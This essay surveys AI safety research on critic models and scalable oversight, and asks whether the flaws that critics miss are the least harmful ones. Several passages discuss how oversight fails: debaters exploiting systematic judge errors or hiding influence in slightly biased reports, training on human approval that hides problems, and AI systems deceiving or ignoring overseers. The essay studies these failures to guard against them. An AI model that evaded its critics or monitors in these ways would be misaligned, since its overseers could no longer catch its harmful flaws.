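# Whether the flaws that critics miss are also the ones that matter least

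## What critics do, and three senses in which a missed flaw can matter less

In AI safety research, a critic is a model, person or team that examines a piece of work and points out its flaws. The work may be a program, a summary, a medical recommendation or a research report, and it is now often produced by an AI system. A missed flaw is a real flaw that remains after the critic has finished. People who build or rely on critics disagree about how much missed flaws matter. Some expect a capable critic to catch nearly every flaw with serious consequences and miss only minor ones, while others expect most of the serious harm to come from the flaws that critics miss. The claim that missed flaws matter less has at least three senses, and the same data can support it in one sense but not in another.

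The typical critic is a language model that takes in a task and an answer and writes comments on the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to comment on code. In one example, a user wants a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a safe directory. ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's path starts with the directory's name. CriticGPT flagged this check as insecure because a symbolic link or a similarly named directory would get around it. The code runs and gives the right result on ordinary inputs, so a hurried reader could easily miss the flaw.

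### Why people use critics

Part of the reason is volume. The evidence is clearest for code, because colleagues review each proposed change, called a pull request, before it enters the codebase, and the reviews leave a record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had called for a doubling of output with AI. After ten months, output had roughly doubled, and so had the load on each reviewer. Automated review soon covered more of the changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which developers later reverted or repaired changes stayed flat, which could mean that any flaws reviewers missed were harmless, or only that nobody had run into them yet.

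Developers elsewhere report the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews and 22% said it had become easier. About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of the pull requests AI agents wrote in popular code repositories had no recorded review, though some maintainers will have read the code without recording a review.

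More reviewers would ease that problem, but they would help less with work that is too hard for the available people to judge. McAleese and colleagues gave their code to contractors with a median of five years of Python experience, who spent a median of about fifty minutes on each item, and CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the known bugs than they did. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and often didn't know the particular library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. Scalable oversight is the general problem of how to supervise AI systems when the supervisor has too little time or skill to check the work directly.

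Critics may help because confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it. Someone who would never have thought of symbolic links can confirm the objection in a minute or two once a critic raises it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) gives evidence that a weaker model's criticism can improve a stronger model even when the weaker one could not reliably solve the task or judge the whole answer. However, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out that for some questions there is no easier task that would help. For example, an answer about how to deal with climate change raises economic questions, which may lead back to predictions about the climate.

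A critic's list of flaws serves different purposes during and after training. During training, a person or a reward model (a model that predicts the score a person would give) scores the answer in light of the criticism, and training then moves the system toward answers that score well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or objects, and a weaker judge turns the exchange into the reward. Optimization pressure is the push that training gives a model toward whatever scores well with its evaluator, and it can change which flaws survive. After training, when people use the system, the critic's comments go to the author or the user, who decides what to fix.

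These two uses call for different critics. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe both at OpenAI. Their training-time checks aim to catch as many mistakes as possible and may raise plenty of false alarms. The code reviewer that they gave to engineers lets some real flaws go in exchange for fewer false alarms, since engineers stop using a noisy tool. They want it to raise a suspected flaw when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Write p for the chance that the suspicion is right, H for the harm that a fix would prevent, V for the cost of having a person check the comment, and F for the further cost of a false alarm. The comment is then worth making when

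$$pH > V + (1 - p)F$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a comment counts as 1 unit of harm and a false alarm adds another 2. A suspected flaw that would do 10 units of harm is then worth raising if the critic is more than 25% sure it is real. For a flaw that would do 1,000 units, the threshold drops to about 0.3%, and a flaw that would do only 1 is never worth a comment. A critic that followed this rule would leave out minor flaws on purpose and report severe ones on slight suspicion. The rule works only if the critic estimates severity well, because it would also leave out a severe flaw that looked trivial.

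Critics are also the first step in a more ambitious scheme, recursive reward modeling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. People first train an agent on tasks whose results they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge a more capable agent on a harder task, for example by summarizing material or solving sub-problems, and the new agent in turn helps with the next. One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing the book. The scheme requires that every helper's task be simpler than the task it helps to judge, and that errors not accumulate from step to step. Leike and colleagues leave the second requirement as an open question. If the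 helpers fail to assess some aspect of the result, the new agent may also push that aspect in an arbitrary and undesirable direction. To prevent this, they suggest having one agent propose the list of things to check and another criticize the list for what it leaves out. McAleese and colleagues regard their critic as only the first step of the scheme and do not know when a second would be worth taking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, considers it premature to rank recursive reward modeling against its rivals for agents in production, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading lab using such oversight protocols in production. Single critics like OpenAI's code reviewer, however, are in daily use.

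### Kinds of flaw, and how to count them

A flaw of commission is something the work says or does wrong, such as a mileage of 60,000 in an advertisement for a used car that has done 160,000. An omission leaves out something the work should contain, as when the seller never mentions that the car spent a night under water in a flood. Selective framing, which is harder to define, means choosing, ordering or emphasising true statements in a way that leads the reader to a false conclusion. For example, the advertisement might open with a page about the new tyres and the clean inspection report, then note in its last line that the gearbox has needed two rebuilds in a year. Every sentence is true and the important fact is included, but most readers will come away thinking the car is reliable.

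Selective framing overlaps with omission when a text misleads by leaving out a fact. A critic can report an omission by naming what is missing, but to report selective framing it has to name the false conclusion and explain how true sentences lead to it.

Researchers have tended to track the first two kinds. Saunders and colleagues sorted criticisms of topic-based summaries into accuracy (the summary gives incorrect information), coverage (it leaves out relevant information), coherence and a catch-all. In one of their coverage examples, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom but doesn't mention that the kingdom is inside the video game Minecraft. Most of the criticisms their model wrote concerned coverage, so critics can find omissions when they have a short source text to compare against. A long medical record is harder to compare against. *Retrieval, not hallucinations,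 will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI tools* (2026) points out that a doctor can check a false statement against the patient's notes, but has nothing to check when the AI tool leaves a fact out.

Severity is how much harm a flaw would do if somebody used the work as it stands. It depends on the use as well as the flaw, so a wrong digit is more severe in a dosage table than in a private notebook. Researchers usually record severity with a few labels. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for code review, uses six, from "trivial" (misspellings, misaligned text) to "critical" (crashes, data loss, severe memory leaks). In its data, 22% of defects are trivial and just under 1% are critical. However, human reviewers raised these defects, and the benchmark excludes changes that later turned out to have introduced bugs. The percentages therefore describe caught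 flaws, and the mix of severities among missed flaws could be quite different.

The detection rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of real flaws of a given kind that a critic reports. Measuring it requires knowing what the real flaws are, and nobody knows that about new work. Experimenters therefore usually plant flaws, so that they know what a critic should find. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other people then found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a critic's suggestions. The drawback of this method is that people choose which flaws to plant. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert were more severe on average, and harder for humans to catch, than bugs that ChatGPT had made and a human had already noticed.

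A high detection rate is also easy to achieve if false alarms aren't penalized, since a critic that objected to every line would score 100%. McAleese and colleagues found a mild version of this in practice. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and an invented one. Describing a critic therefore requires both its detection rate and its false alarm rate, though only the detection rate bears on missed flaws.

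### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that the flaws critics miss are the ones that matter least could mean any of the following.

(a) Missed flaws are milder on average than caught ones.

(b) Residual harm, the total expected harm of all missed flaws, is a small share of the harm that all the flaws together would have done.

(c) The worst missed flaw is tolerable.

Claim (a) is that a critic finds serious flaws more readily than minor ones. It is the easiest claim to test, because it needs only a severity label on each flaw and a record of which ones the critic found. It is also the least useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the work, since a critic can find serious flaws more readily and still miss the flaws that cause most of the damage.

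Claim (b) is the one for a person who uses a great deal of work and lives with the average result. Claim (c) is for a person who could not recover from a single disaster. Which of the two should govern depends on the setting, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Low-stakes alignment*, gives a useful way to tell. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In a low-stakes setting, then, no small number of bad decisions can do serious or irreversible harm, and people can notice bad behavior and retrain the system before much goes wrong. He states the goal for such a setting formally. Over T decisions, the system should fall short of a well-aligned one by no more than the order of

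$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

where ρ is the most that a single decision can cost and k is the number of decisions that pass before retraining catches up. The total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the loss per decision shrinks toward zero. The guarantee means something only if ρk, the damage possible before anyone can retrain, is small next to everything at stake.

In a low-stakes setting, claim (c) holds by assumption. Claim (b) does not follow from it, because individually tolerable flaws add up. Christiano warns that a world in which every decision is low-stakes could still get worse in a thousand small ways, none of which humans understand.

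Medicine is mostly the other kind of setting, and (c) needs its own test there. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), on auditing the errors that clinicians and language models share, advises hospitals to set a separate, tighter ceiling for cases of serious harm before an audit begins. It adds that if about 1% of cases involve serious harm, an audit needs about 1,000 cases to expect ten such events, which is enough to notice a problem but too few for a precise estimate.

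### The arithmetic of residual harm

All three claims draw on the same ingredients. Give each flaw i a severity s and a probability d that the critic catches it. The residual harm is then

$$R = \sum_i s_i\,(1 - d_i)$$

or in words, the sum over all flaws of severity times one minus the detection rate. Dividing R by the total severity gives the share of harm that remains.

A simpler, related formula leaves out severity. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, study a system in which a score picks out the least trustworthy answers for review and the rest go straight to users. They prove that the error rate among the unreviewed answers equals the overall error rate, times the share of errors that the review did not reach, divided by the share of answers that nobody reviewed. For example, if 10% of answers are wrong and reviewing the most doubtful 5% catches 30% of the wrong ones,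 then 0.10 × 0.70 / 0.95, or about 7.4%, of the unreviewed answers are still wrong. The result is exact and useful, but because it treats every error as equally bad, it turns claim (b) into a question about counting errors.

To see why severity matters, suppose a body of work has 1,000 flaws, of which 900 are minor, 90 major and 10 critical. A critical flaw does a thousand times the harm of a minor one, and the critic is somewhat better at finding serious flaws than minor ones.

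| Flaws | Number | Severity | Detection rate | Expected caught | Expected missed | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | 1 | 40% | 360 | 540 | 540 |
| Major | 90 | 10 | 52% | 46.8 | 43.2 | 432 |
| Critical | 10 | 1,000 | 52% | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4,800 |
| All | 1,000 | | 41% | 412 | 588 | 5,772 |

The missed flaws have an average severity of about 9.8 (5,772 divided by 588), and the caught ones average about 14.6, so claim (a) is true. Claim (b) is false on any reasonable reading of "small", because about 49% of the 11,800 in total harm from all 1,000 flaws remains. About 83% of the remaining harm comes from the critical flaws, although the critic is expected to miss fewer than five of them.

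The ordinary detection rate counts every flaw once (41% here), while the severity-weighted rate counts each flaw in proportion to its severity (51% here). Missed flaws are milder on average than caught ones, as (a) requires, whenever the weighted rate is higher than the ordinary rate, even slightly. A critic can therefore satisfy (a) with a weighted rate of 51%, or even 5%, provided the ordinary rate is lower still. Claim (b) is harder to satisfy because it requires a weighted rate close to 100%.

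If the critic caught 95% of critical flaws and its detection rates for other flaws stayed the same, the share of harm that remains would drop from 49% to about 12%. The plain detection rate would rise only from 41.2% to 41.6%, because just ten flaws in a thousand are critical. If the critic instead improved from 40% to 95% on minor flaws, the plain rate would rise to 91%, but about 45% of the harm would remain. Anyone who ranks critics by the plain rate would therefore prefer the second improvement to the first.

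Claim (c) is harder to satisfy than it looks from either figure. If the critic's chances of catching each of the ten critical flaws are independent, a critic with a 52% detection rate will almost certainly miss at least one. At 95%, the chance of missing at least one is still about 40%, and pushing it below 1% would take a detection rate of roughly 99.9% on critical flaws. Someone who could accept 12% of the harm on average might not accept a 40% chance of a failure that cannot be undone.

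The formula also counts every caught flaw as fixed. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by AI, and after 53% of its comments on human-written ones. Many of the ignored comments were presumably wrong or trivial, so the fix rate for severe flaws may be far higher. But leaving even a small share of critical flaws unfixed can add a lot of harm. If the critic catches 95% of critical flaws and authors fix nine out of ten of those, the residual harm from critical flaws rises from 500 to 1,450.

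Most of these results depend on the figure of 1,000 for a critical flaw, and real severity scales are often much flatter. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which scores AI systems that check cancer treatment recommendations, gives its heaviest weight, 0.30, to approving an unsupported therapy, and 0.20 to handling cases where critical information is missing. With weights that close, a severity-weighted score will behave much like an unweighted one. Saunders and colleagues used four labels (minor, medium, major and critical) and intended each to be about twice as severe as the one before, so a critical flaw is worth about eight minor ones.

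If the example uses those weights (1 for minor, 4 for major and 8 for critical) with the same numbers of flaws, raising the detection rate on critical flaws from 52% to 95% lowers the remaining share of harm from 56% to only about 53%, because most of the harm is in the 900 minor flaws. On the original scale, the same improvement lowered it from 49% to 12%. Whether missed flaws matter little therefore depends on how severity is distributed as well as on detection rates, and a table of detection rates by severity label can't settle the question without an estimate of how much worse a critical flaw is than a minor one.

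## The case that capable critics leave only minor flaws

The optimistic view requires a detection rate that climbs steeply with severity, so that the worst flaws almost never survive. A critic that finds serious flaws only slightly more often than minor ones can still leave about half of the harm in place. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, state the view explicitly in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Discussing AI systems that learn from the verdicts of human judges, they call it plausible that "human error is anticorrelated with the severity of error", in which case the remaining errors would be inconsequential. They offer this in a single sentence, as a hope for future work, and their main argument doesn't depend on it.

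A fuller defense can combine four arguments from different people, most of whom supply a premise but stop well short of the conclusion. A flaw with large consequences tends to show up in many places. An opponent who gains by exposing flaws has a reason to look for it. A critic tuned to severity will mention it even when unsure. If the flaw still gets through, retraining may stop it from recurring before the damage mounts.

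### Large consequences leave more traces

A mistake has to change something to do harm, and the more it changes, the more places a critic has to notice it. Suppose an AI system writes a payroll program. If the program misspells a heading, only someone who reads that heading will see the error. If the program pays every employee twice, the total won't match the budget and the payslips won't match the employees' contracts, and either discrepancy would lead a reviewer to recheck the code.

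The argument is informal, but a simple model makes it precise. Say that a flaw leaves k traces and that the critic has an independent chance q of noticing each one. The chance of missing the flaw altogether is then

$$(1 - q)^k$$

Suppose the critic notices any given trace only 10% of the time, and that the number of traces equals the flaw's severity.

| Severity (and number of traces) | Chance of missing every trace | Expected harm left |
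|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.003 |

In this model, flaws of middling severity cause the most expected harm, and a flaw of severity 100 causes less than a trivial one. The chance of missing a flaw falls exponentially with its severity, while the harm it does if missed rises only linearly, so severe flaws add almost nothing to the total. If real critics worked like this, the optimistic view would be right.

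The model has two premises, and both can be false. The first is that more severe flaws leave more traces. But a flaw is often severe because of where it sits, even though the flaw itself is tiny. The insecure file check that CriticGPT flagged took up very little code and gave the right result on ordinary inputs. If a flaw of severity 1,000 leaves a single trace, the critic in the table misses it 90% of the time, so the expected harm is 900.

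The second premise is that the critic notices or misses each trace independently of the others. A reviewer who has never heard of symbolic links is no more likely to catch a problem with them from ten signs than from one. Suppose that in 5% of cases the critic lacks some piece of knowledge that all the traces depend on. The expected harm from a flaw of severity 100 then rises from 0.003 to about 5, because in those cases the critic misses all hundred traces. More traces would not reduce this harm, but adding a critic with different knowledge might.

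### An opponent who wins by exposing flaws

A reviewer has no particular incentive to find the worst flaw in a document, and debate is an attempt to create that incentive. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing flaws in the other's answer.

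"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters answering a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no argument left that they expect to change the judge's mind. They never discuss the beaches or the average temperature in Alaska, because each picks the line of attack most likely to win. The judge therefore sees only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. That path is informative because strong opponents chose it, just as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play.

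The analogy rests on a mathematical result. A judge who can only do quick calculations can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single proposed solution. By watching a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and is believed to be much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate over how many prime numbers a large range contains. If Alice gives a false count, her count must also be false for the lower or upper half of the range, and Bob names a half where it is false. They repeat this with the half he named until one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. This exposes a false count among a billion numbers in about thirty steps, without the judge having to count anything.

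A debater who exposes a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments should win, however many other arguments still stand. This is key to the optimistic view because the best strategy is then to look for the flaw that does most to overturn the answer. Under the original rules, judges also had to vote against any debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that if lies are also easier to refute than truths, the best debaters will never lie.

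The argument depends mostly on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. They tested it on a toy problem in which a neural network had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its lit pixels. With random pixels, the network was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and to 74.4% if the liar could switch digits along the way.

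The lies that still worked clustered on two digits. The liar might pass off a 5 as an 8, for example, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules explain this pattern. Players could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest player could not show the judge a dark patch where an 8 would need a stroke. Even in this tiny game, many of the successful lies seem to have been ones that an honest player could refute only by pointing to something absent.

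Debate stops protecting against a severe flaw when the opponent can't find it, as with "obfuscated arguments" that hide an error from both debaters, or when the judge can't recognize it. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions. But trained debaters influence which questions the judge decides, and if half of those fall within that 1%, the judge gets at least half of them wrong.

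*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a partial remedy in which the debater attacking a claim may overrule the judge's answers on a small share of questions. A claim then survives only if its support doesn't depend on any such small set of answers. But someone still has to choose the population of questions from which that share is taken, and the questions people normally answer may be very different from the ones trained debaters produce.

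A critic also gains from exposing a flaw only if the flaw affects the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyze a version of debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other side can challenge any of them. The reporting debater can slightly bias the reports and still win, and over many rounds these biases can convey a good deal about a matter that the judge was never asked to assess. The result concerns hidden information, and whether anyone is harmed depends on how the debater uses this freedom. But it shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can have influence that no one in the game has a reason to expose.

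Irving and colleagues supply a premise for this argument but don't hold the whole view. They devote a long section to reasons for worry, including that people may believe what they already want to, and they warn that successful lies could be disastrous.

### A critic that reports severe flaws on slight suspicion

A developer can also make a critic prioritize severe flaws by using the flagging rule from OpenAI's account of its code reviewer, which weighs the expected benefit of flagging a flaw against the effort of checking it and the harm of false alarms. If checking takes one unit of effort and false alarms do no further harm, the critic needs to be 50% sure of a flaw when catching it would save 2 units, but only 1% sure when catching it would save 100.

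This rule gives the optimist a near-guarantee. The critic withholds a suspicion only when probability times harm is less than 1, so it never knowingly leaves a flaw whose expected harm exceeds the burden of checking it. Counting false alarms raises this limit to the burden of a check plus that of a false alarm, which was 3 in the earlier example. The limit applies to each suspicion separately, so the total expected harm can still be large. Ten thousand withheld suspicions with an expected harm of 0.9 each add up to 9,000, but checking them all would have imposed a burden of 10,000, so withholding them was the right decision.

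The experience of Trębacz and colleagues shows why the rule is hard to follow where it matters most. A critic that raises every 1% suspicion of a disaster will be wrong about 99 times in 100. OpenAI gave up some recall, the share of real flaws caught, to avoid that kind of noise. Developers can trade recall against precision, the share of comments that are correct, by giving the reviewer written guidelines. These can range from asking for as many findings as possible to asking for only the most critical and certain issues.

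The second kind of guideline combines severity and certainty, which the rule treats separately. Under the rule, a critic should raise a flaw that would be critical even if it is far from certain, but a reviewer set to report only issues that are both critical and certain would not report it.

A better critic can partly avoid the trade-off between catching more flaws and raising more false alarms. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines of code, it found many high-impact problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole codebase and the ability to run programs, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. This is probably the best reply to the complaint about noise, because a critic that can test a suspicion that has a 1% chance of being right can usually confirm or drop it before anyone else has to look at it.

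Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the computation used by the model that wrote the code, the reviewer found a large share of the known high-severity issues. More computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. This favors the optimistic view, but the known issues were comments from an earlier review model that people had confirmed, so the test could not include severe flaws that the earlier model had missed. Performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as the reviewer's computation decreased.

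Cost also matters for a more general reason. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris finds it implausible that a team could spend its whole project budget checking a dangerous action by an early transformative AI system, one not much smarter than people, and still miss the danger. Few serious flaws would then be undetectable in principle. But a project has to oversee a great many actions, and how much it can spend on each one determines how subtle a flaw it can catch. Critics help by making each check cheaper, and the flagging rule helps by sending people to the most valuable checks. Shlegeris argues only the point about cost, and he expects that on a realistic budget some actions may well be too subtle to oversee properly.

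The guarantee covers only the harm that the critic estimates. If the critic is 10% sure of a flaw and estimates its harm at 2, the expected harm is 0.2, so the critic doesn't report it. But if the real harm would have been 1,000, the critic has withheld a suspicion worth 100 checks. The critic also has no estimate for a flaw it never suspects, so no threshold will make it report that flaw.

Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes. But they treat the reviewer as one safeguard among several and call over-reliance on it a serious risk, since teams could start to take a clean review as proof of safety.

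### Retraining before the errors add up

The last argument is that retraining can correct what the critic misses, provided the stakes are low enough to leave time for it. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano explains that nobody has to anticipate every strange situation in advance, because the system trains on the decisions that actually come up. When circumstances change, it may do badly for a while before it adapts, but this does little harm because the stakes of each decision are low. For the simplest kind of training problem, there is a proof that the total shortfall stays within his bound. He expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

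Christiano's argument assumes that developers have a perfect objective, meaning that they can compute how good each decision really was. He assumes this to isolate the problem of finding a good objective from everything else. But retraining removes only the errors that the training signal marks as errors. If that signal comes from a critic, retraining will gradually remove a flaw that the critic misses one week and catches the next, but it won't correct a kind of flaw that the critic never catches, however often developers retrain.

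Buhl and colleagues add a term for this to Christiano's bound. With ε′ as the share of decisions on which the system still errs after training, the total shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho \varepsilon' T$$

The first term is the loss from adapting, and the second is the loss from errors that training leaves in place. Suppose that one decision can lose at most 1 (ρ), that retraining catches up after 10 decisions (k) and that ε′ is 1%, and ignore constant factors. After 10,000 decisions, the loss from adapting is 1,000 and the loss from lasting errors is 100. After a million decisions, both are 10,000. After a hundred million, adapting has added up to 100,000 and lasting errors to a million, so the flaws that training never reaches account for most of the loss in the long run.

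The bound is part of a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues consider AI research inside a company. An agent works in an offline datacenter for perhaps twelve hours and sends out something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacenter. Debates about the agent's actions supply the training signal, and retraining continues throughout. A separate checker then debates the finished paper repeatedly, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

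To show that a system trained through debate is safe, developers would have to establish four things: that training has found nearly the best way to play the debate game, that the best play is mostly honest, that the system stays honest in use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome. For the fourth, they need to show that the agent won't take enough bad actions in one run to sabotage a research project. With 1,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, one bad action is expected. If errors are independent, the chance of sabotage is about 63% when a single bad action is enough, and practically zero when it takes twenty.

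The safety case does not assume that missed errors are mild. Buhl and colleagues say that they have no good way to tell where the training signal fails or what those failures would do, so they treat each remaining error as the worst that the system could manage and rely on the datacenter to contain the harm. In a footnote, they mention that the setting might instead count as low-stakes because the training signal catches the most severe errors. That would bring the optimistic view back in, but low stakes would then depend on how good the critic already is, rather than being a fact about the environment that makes up for an imperfect critic. The other three arguments would first have to establish that the critic is good enough.

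They make their remark about inconsequential errors when discussing systems to which the low-stakes argument no longer applies, because a few mistakes could be disastrous and retraining would come too late. They say they are far from confident in their ideas for such systems, and they think even the low-stakes argument is not strong with current techniques.

Three of the four authors returned to the subject a year later. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) accept that repeated testing corrects most mistakes in most fields. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light waves, until later experiments and theory forced them to give it up. Research on whether an advanced AI system is safe lacks that protection, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before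 anyone found the error. They also expect that training AI researchers to win human approval will leave mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. They think the result could be catastrophic, which doesn't flatly contradict the hopeful sentence of 2025, since an error can be hard to catch and still harmless, but is hard to square with believing that whatever reviewers miss is minor.

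## The case that the worst harms lie in what critics miss

A pessimist about critics can accept that critics catch most serious flaws, because the view requires only one kind of flaw that they hardly ever catch and that sometimes does great harm. The earlier example had 1,000 flaws, ten of them critical. If the critic misses only three critical flaws, all of a kind it cannot detect, it catches 99.7% of the flaws but leaves about a quarter of the harm. The pessimist must show both that such blind spots exist and that the flaws in them are unusually harmful. Most of the arguments support the first claim better than the second.

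### Questions that nobody asked

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a well-known example in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). Someone asks a future language model for a fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, its owner shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to raise the subject. Other people eventually work it out, and because the plans can't be withdrawn, anyone can then build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

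A critic checking this design for errors would find none, because the generator does exactly what the user wanted. The flaw is a missing warning, and nothing in the request or the blueprint indicates that one should be there.

Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. People most want AI's help with problems too complicated for them to understand, which are also the ones whose dangers they are least likely to think of. He would rather have designers build the question in, as some makers of table saws build in a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin. Designers have to think of the danger only once, but users have to think of it every time, and if they forget the crucial question just 1% of the time, it will almost certainly go unasked in at least one of 1,000 dangerous projects.

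Wentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022) extends the point to overseers who read an AI system's reasoning for signs of bad intent. His analogy is the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people were building things nearby and probably weren't thinking about the flower. A powerful AI system could likewise wipe out humanity as a side effect of some huge project. The overseer would find no hostile thoughts and would have to work out the consequences of a very complicated plan on their own.

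Buck Shlegeris, replying to the post, suggests asking the system whether people will be happy with the outcome of its plan. Wentworth doubts that a large organization would ask. He also doubts that the answer would reflect what the system knows, since nobody knows how to train a model to report its knowledge faithfully. And he thinks the question could miss effects that people never notice but would hate if they did.

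William Saunders, who led the work on self-critiquing models, proposes training critics to address the question they miss, which is whether people will be happy with a plan's outcome. Developers would reward a critic whenever its comments leave people unhappy with the expected outcome. He concedes that such a critic might learn to make good plans look bad, so checking it would require debate or a similar method. He considers this hard but possibly tractable. He also asks why a system that can't say whether people will like the result should be able to design a working generator at all. Ramana Kumar answers that developers can measure whether a generator works and train on that, but they have no such measure of whether people will be happy with the outcome.

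Saunders's proposal looks sufficient for the fusion scenario itself. In the story, the model knows about the bomb, and anyone who heard "this design makes an easy nuclear weapon" would see the problem at once. A critic asked to find ways the design could hurt people should catch it. The scenario is therefore a better argument against critics with narrow instructions than against critics in general. One commenter objects that it concerns misuse of a dangerous technology and has little to do with misaligned AI. Misuse may be the right label, but severity depends on what happens when people use the work, whoever is to blame.

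The chaff flower version is harder to answer because the critic may not foresee the harm either. Shlegeris thinks this kind of disaster is much less likely than one that involves deception, because people will be watching for AI systems that gather power, and a system that gives no thought to what they notice will probably give itself away. Rohin Shah adds that, while people can still switch the system off, many of its easiest plans, such as asking them for more resources, would expose it. If it avoids those plans because people would object, it is thinking about deceiving them, and an overseer could detect that. Wentworth replies that AI will be so much more capable than people that it can ignore their resistance, much as a dam builder ignores the bears in the valley. The two sides disagree mainly about how large that difference in capability will be.

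Wentworth gives another example, in which the critic does foresee the harm but the warning doesn't help. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), a medieval lord watches an enemy run water through a heap of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser tells him the powder will explode. Another says the ceremony lets the enemy see from afar. The lord knows no chemistry, so he can't tell which adviser is right, however long they argue. This directly challenges the idea that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.

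The lord could test the powder by throwing a pinch of it on a fire. Wentworth calls experimenting dubious, because the lord would be making explosives in his own backyard, following a procedure he doesn't understand on the word of an adviser he has no reason to trust. But a small enough test would be safe, and many technical disputes allow one, so the example is strongest for disputes that don't.

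### What disasters have in common

Wentworth's main argument in "Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails" is that if AI causes a catastrophe, the process engineers normally use to make things safe must have broken down. In that process, they try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it, which works well in most fields. It usually breaks down because nobody sees the problem in time.

As one example of how problems become hidden, Wentworth describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors. The dashboard looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before, and over time more problems go unnoticed. Wentworth thinks training AI systems on human approval has the same effect, because it removes the problems people see and favors the ones they overlook.

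Even if disasters come from invisible problems, most invisible problems may not be disastrous. A flaw that somebody catches and fixes does no harm, so nearly all harm comes from flaws that people missed or left alone, however good the critic is. If one critic misses 1,000 flaws, one of them disastrous, and another misses ten, all of them disastrous, then every disaster in both cases comes from a missed flaw. But the chance that a missed flaw is disastrous is 0.1% for the first critic and 100% for the second. Studying disasters can therefore show how often their causes were missed, but not how likely a missed flaw is to be disastrous, which is the question in dispute.

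The argument still serves Wentworth's purpose, which is to decide what researchers should work on. If ordinary engineering will deal with the visible problems, extra effort is better spent on the hidden ones, even if most of those turn out to be harmless.

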